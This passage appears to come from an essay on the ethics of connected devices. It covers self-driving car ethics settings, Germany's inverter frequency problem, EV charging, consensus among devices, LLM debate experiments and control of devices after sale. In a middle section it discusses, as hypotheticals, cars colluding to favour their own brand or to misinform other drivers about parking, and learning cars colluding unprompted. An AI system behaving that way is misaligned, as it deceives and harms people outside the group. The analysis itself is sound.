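Supporters of personal settings argue that people disagree about whom a car should save when it cannot save everyone, and that neither a government nor a manufacturer has the moral authority to decide for them. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller replied in 2016 that a mandatory setting, the same in every car and designed to minimize harm, would be in everyone's interest. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) gives the figures from their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each person is equally likely to be in either. In a dilemma between the cars, an average of 1.5 people die if both cars have selfish settings, compared with 1 under the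 mandatory setting.

These figures follow if one person is alone in one car, the other two are together in the other, only one car's occupants can survive, and each car is equally likely to be the one that can control the outcome. With selfish settings, that car protects its own passengers, so one or two people die, with equal probability. With the mandatory setting, which minimizes deaths, the person travelling alone always dies. Someone who does not know where they will be sitting therefore has a 1/2 chance of dying with selfish settings and a 1/3 chance with the mandatory one.

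The same assumptions give the risk when people choose differently. The table shows the chance that Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's example, dies in such a dilemma, if any car she rides in uses her setting:

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimizes deaths | Everyone else protects their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect her own passengers | 1/6 | 1/2 |

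Johanna lowers her risk by 1/6 if she chooses the selfish setting, whatever the others do. The others have the same reason to choose it. They then all face a risk of 1/2, instead of the 1/3 they would face if they all chose the considerate setting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to choose the considerate setting would not help much, because drivers are mostly strangers who cannot inspect each other's settings or retaliate later. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should not let drivers choose the setting.

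### A knob for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore the opposite policy. Their car has a knob with three settings. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers, and in impartial mode it gives everyone's life equal weight. A parent could change the setting when a child gets in. If the passengers are in no danger, as when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the knob has no effect and the car minimizes deaths.

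Their main argument is about legal responsibility. A human driver who stays on course to save her own life, and kills a pedestrian, may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger. The defence may not apply to a programmer who writes the same choice into a car, because the programmer is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think that programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger would be unjustifiable in any jurisdiction. The defence may be available to a passenger who sets the knob, because her own life is at stake. She could still owe the victims compensation, and her insurance would presumably cost more in egoistic mode.

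Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly between the extremes. Suppose a passenger sets the weight of her own life at 0.6 and that of a pedestrian at 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and chooses the action with the lower result. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve. An impartial car, which gives both lives equal weight, would swerve in both cases.

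Extreme settings produce results that are hard to defend. A passenger who values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare herself a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this, and they leave regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability.

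A legal limit on selfishness would bring the two positions closer together. If a car could value its passenger at most five times as much as a stranger, it would have to swerve to save a stranger from certain death whenever the passenger's risk of dying was below 20%. With a limit of one, every car would have to value a stranger at least as much as its passenger. Much of the disagreement would then be about where to set the limit.

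### Testing the payoffs

Insurance could change the incentives without a compulsory setting. When Johanna's selfish setting makes a difference, it saves her and kills two other people, so the expected harm to others is twice her benefit. If she has a one-in-a-million chance each year of being in such a dilemma, and insurers value every life at $10 million, the selfish setting is worth $1.67 a year to her and costs others $3.33. An annual surcharge of $3.33 on the selfish setting would give her a reason to choose the considerate one. But these figures are assumptions, and insurers would struggle to find better ones, because such accidents are rare and investigators seldom know what would have happened if the car had swerved. Some people would also pay the surcharge to keep the selfish setting.

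The game assumes that the three people don't know which of them will be alone, but many people do know. In the example, someone who always drives alone is certain to die in a dilemma under the mandatory setting but has an even chance of surviving if everyone is selfish. The mandatory setting instead benefits a family that always travels together. Gogoll and Müller's claim that it serves everyone's interest therefore holds only if people judge the rule as if they didn't know their own travel habits. That is a respectable way to choose a fair rule, but it is a moral requirement that a self-interested commuter could reject.

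The number of passengers also matters less than the example suggests. If each car carries one person, somebody dies whichever setting the cars have, so the mandatory setting saves nobody. It also saves nobody if the deciding car can't tell how many people are in the other one. The other car could send the number, but its owner would have a reason to exaggerate. The argument for a mandatory setting is stronger when the probabilities of death differ. If each car is set to kill a stranger rather than accept a 2% risk to its own passenger, selfish settings kill many people even when everyone travels alone. The best case for a compulsory limit therefore rests more on small risks that people refuse to take than on the choice between one life and two.

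Pedestrians have no setting to choose, so they gain from a rule against selfish cars and give up nothing for it, unless they also ride in cars. This is a simpler argument for a legal limit than the prisoner's dilemma, because drivers would be imposing a risk on people who are not players in that game. The necessity defence may not fit every passenger. In a robotaxi such as Waymo's, the company would probably choose one setting for the whole fleet, and the company, like a programmer, would not be in danger itself.

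A compulsory impartial setting may also lack public support. As mentioned earlier, people are reluctant to buy cars with such a setting, and Contissa and colleagues report that most people also seem to disapprove of a law requiring them. Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, ahead of the rest of the world, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings and proposes having none. However, a car without an ethics setting will still brake or swerve in some way, and its makers will have influenced how it does so.

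### The 50.2 hertz problem

Devices can cause harm together even when nobody is selfish. The current in the European power grid completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. This frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, explains that German requirements from 2005 and 2006 made solar panels and other generators on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which connects solar panels to the grid, can measure the frequency and switch the panels off without receiving a message. The rule makes sense for a single roof, because its panels stop adding power when the grid already has too much.

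Germany had negligible solar power when the requirements came in, but by 2012 it had about 31 gigawatts, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* cites an Ecofys study which found that about 9 gigawatts could switch off at the same instant on a sunny day. The European grid's reserve can cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. A small surplus of power could therefore have turned into a severe shortage and possibly a blackout. No owner could have caused this alone, since a 30-kilowatt solar system is only one hundred-thousandth of the reserve.

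Estimates of the danger vary. Döring gives a worst case of 14 gigawatts for Germany. *Assessment of the System security with respect to disconnection rules* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, estimates that small generators with unsuitable settings totalled about 35 gigawatts across continental Europe by the end of 2010, mainly in Germany and Italy. Both figures are far above the reserve.

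The trigger was also realistic, since the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, before the country had much solar power. ENTSO-E points out that the faulty behaviour can stay hidden until a severe event occurs. An inspector who tested a single inverter would have found that it complied with the rule.

### Refitting the inverters

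Germany changed the settings for new systems first and then, in July 2012, ordered grid companies to refit existing ones. Under the order, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), the preferred method is for inverters to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Some older inverters could only switch fully on or off. On the low-voltage network, technicians had to give each of these one of 16 cut-off points between 50.25 and 51 hertz, so that each point covered an equal share of the total capacity. If all 9 gigawatts had used this method, each step of 0.05 hertz would have removed about 0.56 gigawatts, well within the reserve. The inverters also had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, to keep them from switching on and off repeatedly.

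The new rule still works without messages, but a central body arranged for the frequency values to differ. Grid operators worked from a shared list of values, and *System Stability Regulation*, a notice on their joint website, warned that the values for individual inverters might still change. Choosing values at random could have worked nearly as well. If 315,000 systems of similar size each picked one of the 16 values at random, about 19,700 would pick each value, and the count would rarely differ from that average by more than a few hundred. The advantage of the list was that an inspector could check each inverter against it.

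The figure of 315,000 comes from FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), written for a German forum on grid technology. It estimated that the refit would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system. Technicians had to visit most sites because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems much larger than 100 kilowatts. They could refit 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month. The total in later counts was about 400,000 systems, which would take about three years to refit at the highest monthly rate.

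The legal deadline for the smallest systems covered was the end of 2014. In August of that year, pv magazine (2014) reported that technicians had refitted only about half, delayed by the number of grid companies, owners, installers and inverter makers involved. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, so most family homes needed no refit. By then the ministry was dealing with the reverse fault, in which wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, just when the grid most needed their power. About 21,000 more facilities needed new settings.

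The repairs seem to have worked. Clean Energy Wire reports that solar inverters across Europe have had to respond in stages since 2018, and that this has steadied the frequency in some cases. According to pv Europe, the engineering professor Bernd Engel says that since 2012 German systems have reduced their output gradually instead of simply switching off.

The case complicates the earlier argument that central control treats similar cases alike. A central rule made every inverter behave the same way, which created the danger. The remedy required installers to treat identical inverters differently, so as grid frequency rises, an owner with a cut-off at 50.25 hertz stops selling power before a neighbour with a cut-off at 51. That owner loses very little income because such events are rare and short, but a regulator who insisted on equal treatment would have left the fault in place.

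### A thousand cars at the cheap hour

Electric cars can create the same problem on a single street. Suppose 1,000 cars share a power line built for 4 megawatts. Each needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, and electricity gets cheaper at midnight. If every car starts charging then, they draw 7 megawatts and overload the line. If they spread the same charging evenly over eight hours, they draw an average of 1.75 megawatts, less than half the line's capacity.

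Random choice alone can spread out the charging. If each car picks one of four two-hour slots at random, about 250 cars will charge in each slot, usually give or take 30. The line overloads only if 572 cars charge in the same slot, which is so unlikely that a planner could ignore the risk. The cars don't need to exchange messages or reveal anything about their owners. The method also works when many owners are selfish. If 400 owners insist on the midnight slot and the other 600 cars choose at random, about 550 cars will charge at midnight, just below the overload level.

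Random delays don't depend on need. A nurse who leaves for work at four in the morning might get the last charging slot, while the car of someone on holiday gets the first. An override for urgent trips would solve this if fewer than about 40% of owners used it at the same time. But if electricity is cheap only in the hour after midnight, owners have a reason to use the override even when they don't need it, because charging later costs more.

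Prices could encourage waiting instead, but a single price for everyone can worsen the crowding. The cheap hour in the example is a price signal, and it caused the overload. Moving it to two o'clock would just move all the cars to that hour. Giving homes different cheap hours would spread out the charging, as would a price that rose with the load on the line. With a changing price, cars that all stopped charging at the same price would cause the same problem as the inverters, so they would need to reduce their charging gradually or have different price limits. Prices also influence only the owners who pay them. SMARD, a German electricity market information service, warns that small solar installations that feed in power regardless of demand can put the stability of the grid frequency at risk as their number grows.

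The remedies differ in what someone has to arrange beforehand and in what the cars need each night:

| Remedy | Arranged beforehand | Needed while charging |
|---|---|---|
| Random start times | One rule in every maker's software | Nothing |
| Slower charging when voltage drops | One rule in every maker's software | A voltage reading at the charger |
| Different cheap hours for different homes | A tariff from the electricity company | A clock |
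| A price that follows the load | A meter on the line and a pricing formula | Regular price messages |
| A controller that schedules every car | Authority to command the cars | Requests from cars and commands to them |

Chargers that slow down when the voltage drops would behave most like the repaired inverters. A heavily loaded line has a lower voltage, which each charger can measure for itself. Chargers could not use the grid's frequency to detect that one street is overloaded, because it is nearly the same across the continent. Relying on voltage would be unfair in its own way, because voltage tends to be lowest at the far end of the line, and the people who live there would wait longest for a full battery.

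Only the last two remedies need a central system while the cars are charging, and only the controller could give the nurse the first slot without relying on her neighbours' restraint. To do so, it would have to know when she leaves for work. All five remedies need somebody to set a common rule or a tariff in advance, because if one maker's cars delayed charging while a competitor's charged at midnight, the first maker's cars would cost more to run.

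### Cars that favour their own brand

Makers could also program their devices to cooperate at other people's expense. Loke raises the possibility that one manufacturer's cars might collude against other brands. He also imagines cars that take turns dominating parking spaces, or that work together to misinform outsiders about where the free spaces are. He poses these as questions and reports no actual cases. Such cars would serve their owners well but harm drivers outside the group.

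Some favouritism would be hard to call wrong. If cars of one brand tell only each other about free parking spaces, other drivers are no worse informed, although they will find fewer spaces. Sending other cars to a full car park is plain deception. Letting cars of the same brand merge into traffic more readily than others falls between the two. A large maker gains more from this than a small one because its cars meet each other more often. Buyers would therefore have a reason to choose the biggest brand.

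Cars might also collude without being instructed to. Learning cars rewarded for short journeys could discover that yielding to certain cars shortens their own journeys, because those cars yield in return. Cars with the same software would be the most likely to return the favour. Chaput and colleagues argue that a designer cannot assume that other agents will share a device's ethical preferences, or consider ethics at all. A considerate car among colluding cars would lose a little time at every junction, much as Johanna would bear more risk among selfish drivers.

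An outside tester could look for favouritism by sending two cars, one of which identifies itself as a rival brand, through the same junctions and comparing how often other cars give way to each. The test would need thousands of journeys, because a car may have many good reasons not to yield on any one of them. It requires no access to the software, so it would also detect behaviour that the makers never intended.

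A few carmakers can agree to be fair more easily than millions of drivers can. They deal with each other repeatedly, can test each other's cars, and can retaliate. But they could also agree to disadvantage newcomers, so a regulator would have to watch the agreement as well as the cars.

Devices of one make may also act together because someone commands them to. Many of Germany's solar inverters come from China, and Clean Energy Wire reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has warned that a new solar law could leave the power supply open to Chinese interference. Different cut-off frequencies would not protect against a command to switch off every inverter of one make at once.

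## How devices can decide together

The locks, cars and inverters described so far caused trouble partly because they did not try to agree. The simplest way to agree is to vote before any of them acts, though a vote can go wrong even when every device is honest. Devices that run language models can also exchange reasons, which may change the group's moral judgement.

### Voting and shared mistakes

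Suppose five devices near the fire door each judge whether someone is in the corridor. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Five mediocre detectors therefore match a single detector that is right 94.2% of the time, and eleven would reach 98.8%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785. The effect reverses when each device is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

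The gain also disappears if the devices make the same mistakes. Five cameras that run the same recognition model may all miss a person who is crawling under the smoke. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one camera. If something fools all five in only 10% of fires and they err independently in the rest, with each camera still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right 89% of the time. Adding more cameras with the same model can never raise that above 90%.

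Experiments with language models also give reason to doubt that more copies help much. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups of identical models discussed a logic puzzle. Groups of three finished with an average score of 0.789 and groups of five with 0.798, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *POIROT* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of model answers in a vote. That would happen if some questions were so hard that the model usually got them wrong, as in the 40% example.

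A simple majority vote treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With five independent devices, it misses a person in the corridor 5.8% of the time and falsely detects one equally often. If two votes are enough to count as a detection, misses fall to 0.7% but false detections rise to 26%. Whoever writes the voting rule must therefore decide how much risk of smoke on the stairs to accept in order to reduce the risk of leaving someone behind.

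All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. If the devices vote on whether a rescue justifies letting smoke spread, the result may only reflect who owns the most devices. For example, a landlord with forty connected doors would outvote thirty tenants with one smart speaker each.

### Consistent votes that produce a contradiction

Voting can go wrong even when every device reasons correctly. Suppose the door should open only if someone is behind it and the smoke is tolerable. Three devices judge the situation:

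| | Someone is behind the door | The smoke is tolerable | The door should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device B | Yes | No | No |
| Device C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each device is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for opening the door and rejects opening it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule for combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

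- It works for any consistent judgements that the devices might make.
- It gives every device the same weight.
- It settles each question only from the devices' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- It answers every question, and its answers never contradict each other.

The example of the three devices shows why. If all devices count equally and the same rule applies to every question, only the number of votes can matter. "Someone is behind the door", "the smoke is tolerable" and "the door should not open" each have two votes. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which contradict each other. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three. Rejecting "the door should not open" means opening the door, even though the group has also denied that anyone is behind it.

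A designer therefore has to drop one of the conditions:

| Way out | Result at the door | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two conditions and deduce the action | It opens | Two of the three devices judged that it should stay shut |
| Vote only on the action | It stays shut | The group has no reasons to give, and the devices' records seem to support opening |
| Let device A decide | It opens | Nothing corrects A's mistakes, and anyone who hijacks A controls the door |
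| Accept only what all three devices accept | The group answers none of the questions | The door needs a fallback |

Copies of one model that receive the same data would avoid the dilemma by never disagreeing, but they would then share their mistakes.

Voting on the conditions and voting on the action also differ in accuracy. Suppose each device judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. When someone is behind the door and the smoke is tolerable, voting on the conditions opens the door 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the action. When someone is there but the smoke is too thick, voting on the conditions wrongly opens the door 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the action. Voting on the conditions is therefore better for the person in the corridor but slightly worse for the people on the stairs.

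Voting on the conditions also lets an investigator check each one against the facts later. But "tolerable" is partly a moral term. Devices B and C may have the same smoke reading but different norms about how much smoke other people should have to breathe. A vote would hide this disagreement, which a system like Jiminy tries to resolve by argument.

### Devices that send false messages

A hijacked device can vote for whatever its attacker wants. If one of the five detectors always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least three of the four honest ones are, which happens 82% of the time, barely better than one honest device working alone. With two hijacked detectors, all three honest ones have to be right, and the figure falls to 51%.

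These figures assume that every device receives the same votes. But a hijacked device can send different messages to different devices, so that they act on conflicting versions of events. Engineers call such faults Byzantine because in 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the problem to that of Byzantine generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, when some of them are traitors.

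Suppose a building has an east and a west staircase, and a sensor reports to two locks which staircase is free of smoke. The upstairs lock opens one staircase, and the downstairs lock opens the exit at the bottom of one. Both locks must choose the same side, or people will walk down to a locked exit. If the sensor is working properly, they must also choose the side it reported. The locks can compare messages, but any one of the three devices might send false messages because of a fault or an attack.

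Suppose the sensor sends "east" to both locks, but the downstairs lock has been hijacked and falsely reports that it received "west". The upstairs lock should choose east, because the sensor is working correctly. Now suppose the sensor is hijacked instead, and sends "east" upstairs and "west" downstairs. The downstairs lock correctly reports "west", so the upstairs lock receives the same messages as before and again chooses east. By the same reasoning, the downstairs lock has to follow the sensor's message rather than its neighbour's report, and chooses west. No program for the locks can prevent this disagreement, because the upstairs lock cannot tell the two situations apart.

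A third lock solves the problem. Each lock forwards the sensor's message to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions it then has. If one lock is hijacked, each of the others still has two true versions, one from the sensor and one from the other working lock. If the sensor is hijacked instead, all three locks work correctly, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same choice. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that, in general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 devices to withstand *f* hijacked ones, so less than a third of the group can be hijacked.

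Digital signatures reduce this number. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce and any device can check. The hijacked downstairs lock could no longer pass off "west" as the sensor's message, because it could not forge the signature. If the sensor itself signed both "east" and "west", the two locks would detect this when they compared messages, and both could follow a default such as releasing both exits. Three devices are then enough to tolerate one that sends false messages. With signatures, reliable devices can agree on what a sender reported however many of the others send false messages. If the devices vote, though, the reliable ones must still outnumber the others.

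A signature proves which device sent a message but not that the message is true. A hijacked sensor can sign a false report with its real key, and an uncompromised one will sign a false report if someone holds a lighter under it. Agreement among devices doesn't prevent this, because all the locks might agree to send people down the smoky staircase. Signatures also require someone to issue the keys and cancel those of hijacked devices, which a central authority usually does.

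### What agreement costs in time

Reaching agreement takes several rounds of messages. In each round, every device has to wait until a deadline, in case a missing message is only late. In the worst case, withstanding *f* liars takes at least *f* + 1 rounds, and signatures do not lower that minimum. The table gives the cost of agreeing on a single report with the original unsigned method, if each round lasts an assumed 0.2 seconds:

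| Liars withstood | Devices needed | Rounds | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 | 0.8 seconds |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 108,384 | 1 second |

Later methods use far fewer messages, but none can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds. A device with one second to act could therefore guard against three devices that send false messages and still have a fifth of a second to move its latch. In a vote, the devices must agree on every member's report, which takes the same number of rounds but many times more messages. A battery-powered lock that switches on its radio only once a second would miss the deadline in the first round.

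The deadlines depend on a reliable network. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time, no fixed procedure can guarantee a decision when even one device might stop working. An attacker can exploit this without lying to any device. Loke warns that devices must guard against floods of spurious messages, which could delay genuine ones past the deadline.

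A car about to hit a child doesn't have time to ask a remote service or reach agreement with other cars, so it should brake first and inform them afterwards. A group of doors has more time to agree, since smoke usually takes longer than half a second to fill a staircase.

Reaching agreement also reduces privacy, because the devices have to share information. Loke gives the example of cars that exchange their routes to avoid congestion, and notes the need to ensure that nobody stores this information or uses it for anything else.

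### How many devices are hijacked

In July 2025 Google sued the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of hijacked devices that Google estimated at more than 10 million. Most were cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors running the open-source version of Android. The security company Human had counted more than a million in March, and the difference may reflect counting methods as well as growth. Some devices were already infected when customers bought them. The operators used the network mainly for advertising fraud and for selling access to people's home internet connections.

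There are around 20 billion connected devices by industry estimates, so BadBox 2.0 controlled roughly one in 2,000. Other criminal networks control more. If hijacked devices were distributed randomly at this rate, the chance that a group of four contained two or more would be about 1.5 in a million, and a system designed to withstand one device sending false information would be very safe.

But people don't buy devices at random. A landlord who orders forty locks from one maker may get forty with the same weakness, and one attack could then turn them all into liars in an afternoon. To keep liars below a third of the group after an attack on any one maker, the building would need devices from at least four makers, each supplying less than a third. Buying different brands would not be enough, because BadBox 2.0 infected products sold under many brands. Using four makers would also make the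 devices' honest mistakes more independent, but the system would be more expensive to maintain, and the makers would have to support a common procedure for reaching agreement.

### Language models that discuss a dilemma

Devices that run language models could discuss a case before they vote. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether discussion changes the moral judgements of six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model first rated how acceptable a decision was in a series of moral dilemmas, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, instructed to work towards a consensus. Finally, each copy gave a private rating.

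Keshmirian and colleagues distinguished personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person to help more people, from impersonal ones, in which the harm is less direct. In an example from their later poster, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version and pressing a hospital override that will end the patient's life in the impersonal one.

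The models gave higher ratings on personal dilemmas after a group discussion than they did alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.594 on a logarithmic scale). A model with a 50% chance of rating an action 5 or higher would have a 64% chance after discussion. The shift appeared in all six models. It was largest in Gemma 3 (1.65) and smallest in GPT-4.1 (0.57), where it was significant only in groups of three. The poster gives a slightly higher overall coefficient of 0.635. Ratings on impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

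A fire door that lets in smoke harms people indirectly, so its decision resembles the impersonal dilemmas, where discussion made no clear difference. A care robot's decision whether to hold down a patient who is attacking others is closer to the personal dilemmas. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about groups of care robots than about groups of fire doors.

### Why the ratings changed

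Groups of people also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. One explanation is that sharing a decision lowers stress, and another is that groups pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the shift in the models. They suggest that some became less sensitive to moral norms in groups, while others became more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as people close to them.

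The shift in ratings is better established than any explanation of it, and the evidence for greater impartiality is weak. The first version of the paper reports an increase in impartiality across all the models combined, but no individual model had a significant increase and three had a significant decrease. Acceptance of harm as a means to an end rose significantly in five of the six models. Keshmirian and colleagues also changed some of their descriptions. The first version describes GPT-4.1 in groups as more willing to make exceptions to moral rules when the benefit is large, while the poster describes it as impartial and more focused on outcomes.

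The wording of the prompts could also account for part of the shift. The group prompts told the models to seek consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it, and the solo prompt did not. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated a different study of single models and found that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several, but it was often refusing to answer a question phrased as "Should I...?". When he asked instead whether the action was morally permissible, all four models he tested tended to give utilitarian answers to the standard trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several.

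The models are also old, released between September 2024 and April 2025, and no exact replication with newer ones seems to have appeared by October 2026. The six rated written stories, many of them classics that were probably in their training data, and had no sensors, deadline or power to act. Six rounds of written discussion would take far too long in a fire, but might suit slower decisions, such as whether a building's cameras should keep recordings of visitors.

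### What discussion adds to a vote

Related studies disagree about how often discussion changes a model's answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) tested groups of two or three models on 50 questions from a collection of opinion surveys. Over a complete debate, the models kept their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even when the researchers made them start from opposing positions. This is compatible with the Keshmirian result, because a model can change its rating from 3 to 4 without switching sides.

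Some models change their moral verdicts much more often than others when they debate. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When both models answered at the same time in each round, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3% of disputes, compared with 28% to 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% to 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A consensus between GPT-4.1 and either of the others was therefore usually GPT-4.1's original opinion. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to follow the others, so the order of speaking affected the verdict. Between 9% and 17% of the simultaneous debates still had no consensus after four rounds, and a group of devices would have needed a fallback in those cases.

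Discussion can also make a group look more certain than it should. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among copies of a small Qwen model raised the rate of unanimous answers on moral trade-offs by 37 percentage points. But debate improved accuracy over a simple vote mainly on academic reasoning questions, and elsewhere it didn't help or made things worse. When a model changed its answer on moral trade-offs or ethical frameworks, about three quarters of the time the change was settled after it had read the other messages but before it wrote its own argument. If a resident reads that all the devices agreed, the reasons they give may have been written after the decision.

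*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* recommends giving the members of a group different information or tools, but leaves testing this to future work. Connected devices often have this advantage already. A door with a heat sensor and a camera on the stairs can each provide information the other lacks, whereas two copies of a model that read the same story can exchange only opinions.

### Mixed groups and larger groups

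The poster by Keshmirian and colleagues also describes tests that mixed different models. Pairs of identical models became more willing to accept harm (coefficient 0.29), while pairs of different models became less willing (−0.30). Pairs also became less willing when the researchers told one model to reason from duties and the other from consequences, but more willing when they told both to reason from duties. The researchers recommend building dissent into groups of models to prevent a runaway consensus.

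Mixing models does not reliably cancel the shift, though. Pairs of models of different sizes shifted towards accepting harm by 1.40, much more than identical pairs did. A building might well have this combination, with a large model in the hub and small ones in the robots. A shift away from accepting harm may not be an improvement either, since nobody has established which ratings are right. A designer who uses a mixed group to cancel the shift assumes that the models' solo judgements were better.

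The number of devices can matter as much as the mixture. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of identical models playing a simple game. Two members at a time each chose one of two words, and both scored points if the words matched. Each member remembered only its last five encounters. Groups usually settled on a single word, but not always the one their members preferred at first. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama model preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Four different models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but two of them settled on "her" when grouped with copies of themselves, and the other two settled on "his".

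Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached a consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two members to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The larger groups were simulated using the models' measured probabilities of choosing each word, and the game had no moral stakes, so it is unclear whether moral judgements would behave the same way. If they do, a manufacturer that tests three of its robots together could get a different answer from the one 300 would reach in a hospital.

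## Ownership, updates and liability once devices are in use

A manufacturer can test its robots in groups of every size, but the results hold only for the software it tested. If the robots stay connected after the sale, the manufacturer can replace that software overnight. The buyer then owns a machine whose behavior depends partly on the manufacturer's later decisions, and other people may also have claims on it.

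### Updates after the sale

On 28 March 2025, Amazon remotely withdrew a setting that had let some Echo speakers in the United States turn spoken requests into text at home and send Amazon only the text. From then on, the speakers sent the recordings, and Amazon's data centres did the work of turning them into text. Amazon explained that its new AI features needed the data centres' computing power and that few customers had used the setting. Those few had presumably cared about it, but they could only accept the change or stop using the speaker.

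Remote updates are still worth having, as the contrast between Waymo's quick recall and the slow refitting of Germany's solar inverters shows. But the same channel can carry both a repair and a new norm. A landlord who accepts a security fix for a fire door may also receive a stricter limit on how much smoke the door will let onto the stairs. In his slides *Internet of Things* (2017), Vint Cerf, who works at Google and helped design the internet's basic protocols, asks where updates come from, whether anyone has tampered with them, and who will fix bugs and for how long. Even if a digital signature shows that an update came from the maker, the owner may not agree with what it changes.

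### Who may command a device

A maker that can update a machine may also be able to stop it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to shield them from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one bus, could access that bus over the mobile network to update its software and diagnose faults. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could disable the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive updates remotely.

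Ruter had found a capability but no evidence that anyone had misused it. Yutong said it used the data for maintenance and improvement. Ruter planned to delay incoming signals so it could inspect updates before they reached a bus. This would give the owner a chance to object but would slow urgent repairs. A family with a connected lock doesn't have the resources that a transport company has to inspect updates this way.

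More parties can claim control over the devices in a home than over a bus. Cerf's slides list residents and guests, parents and children, and emergency access for fires, break-ins and medical crises. They also include the question of what happens after guests leave. If a landlord installs a connected lock on a rented flat, the landlord owns the lock, the tenant lives in the flat, and the manufacturer runs the service that opens the lock remotely. Police may have a warrant to enter. The electricity company may also send commands to the heating, as happened with the thermostats in Colorado.

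Owning a device doesn't settle who may control it. A landlord who owns a flat's lock isn't entitled to walk in at will, but the lock normally accepts commands from whoever controls its account, which may well be the landlord. A former partner who set up the heating account could keep control of the heating after moving out. Jiminy's software could store each party's norms, but someone would still have to tell it when the tenant changes and whose norms take priority during a burglary.

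### People who never agreed to the device

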